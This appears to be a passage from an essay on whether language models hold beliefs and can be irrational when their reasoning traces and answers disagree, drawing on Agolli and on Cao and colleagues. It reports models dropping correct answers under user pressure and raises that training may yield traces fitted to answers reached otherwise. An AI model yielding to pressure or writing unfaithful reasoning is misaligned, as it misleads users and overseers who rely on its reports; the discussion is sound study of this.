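Interpretationism limits how irrational a model could be. If we attribute beliefs to a model because they make sense of its behavior, then the more often its answers conflict with its reasoning, the less reason we have to think it has beliefs at all. This fits Scanlon's view that only a generally rational creature can be irrational on a particular occasion.

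Other philosophers look for beliefs among a model's internal states. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that a state must meet to count as a belief, which according to Agolli are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use condition would exclude information that researchers can find in a model but that the model does not use. The paper leaves open whether any model meets the conditions.

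Strict irrationality, though, requires a model to judge its reasons for its beliefs as well as to have beliefs. A model with judgment-sensitive attitudes should give up a conclusion when someone shows that the grounds for it are bad, and keep it when someone merely objects. Agolli cites studies in which models abandoned correct answers because a user challenged them, which suggests that they sometimes respond to pressure instead of reasons. People do this too, but they also have long records of changing their minds for good reasons.

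A skeptic might say that the model is only writing a character's thoughts in its reasoning trace. A model can write Oliver's speech about explosives as easily as an engineer's reply to it, and a novelist isn't irrational because she writes about a man who lights a cigarette while thinking that he shouldn't. Perhaps the model is writing as a careful doctor, and nobody holds the doctor's judgments. A mismatch between the trace and the answer would then be a flaw in the writing, or even a convincing portrait of someone irrational.

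This objection is strongest when the model only writes text, and weaker if the doctor's judgments also guide the model's actions over many tasks, such as ordering tests and changing prescriptions. If a novelist started treating her own children according to a character's medical opinions, we would begin to think the opinions were hers.

Another possibility is that the conflicting attitudes have no single holder. If one juror thinks the defendant is guilty and another thinks the evidence is too weak to show it, their views conflict, but neither is irrational. Agolli points out that a model might write that the software has a flaw, and later write that its analysis doesn't justify this, only because it has received two different prompts. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) cites findings that models respond differently when asked for an opinion and when asked what they would do.

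Agolli's experiment might not settle this, because two separate systems could also vary independently. We think of the woman's belief and her judgment as belonging to one person partly because they affect each other. Her judgment makes her try to stop believing that her brother is alive, even though she fails. Evidence that a model's assessment has some influence on its conclusions, even if it doesn't always change them, would make it more natural to attribute both to one agent.

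### What to do about a mismatch

A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer matters even if nobody can say whether models have beliefs. If a trace concludes that the rash is measles and the answer is "allergy", a doctor who reads both shouldn't treat the trace as support for the answer. She should examine the patient rather than simply prefer the trace, since Cao and colleagues found that the answers were more often right.

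Developers can also train models to avoid mismatches, but a trace that agrees with the answer may still not be what the answer rests on. When Cao and colleagues added a reward for traces that supported the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mismatch rate on one set of puzzles fell from 16% to 3%, while its accuracy hardly changed (76.1% to 76.6%). If the model had just started giving the answers its old traces implied, its accuracy would probably have fallen, so the traces themselves probably changed. The model may have learned to write better reasoning and rely on it, or it may have learned to write traces that fit answers it reaches in some other way.

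Agolli uses an invented example to show why a model shouldn't always give up a conclusion that it judges unjustified. Out of 1,000 conclusions that a reviewer has warned about, only 100 rest on sound reasoning. The model's assessment of its own reasoning is right in 920 cases. But the model also has an internal signal of sound reasoning that the assessment can't use, and this signal leads it to keep 101 conclusions that the assessment rejects. Of these, 57 rest on sound reasoning, so the assessment, though usually right, is wrong in most of the cases where the model goes against it.

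The exact figures depend on Agolli's assumptions, but the point holds whether the conflict is between two attitudes of one agent or between the outputs of two processes. He suggests having the model keep the 101 disputed conclusions for now and check each one before reporting it. The model also keeps 39 conclusions that pass its assessment. Only one of those rests on bad reasoning, so checking them isn't worthwhile in his example.
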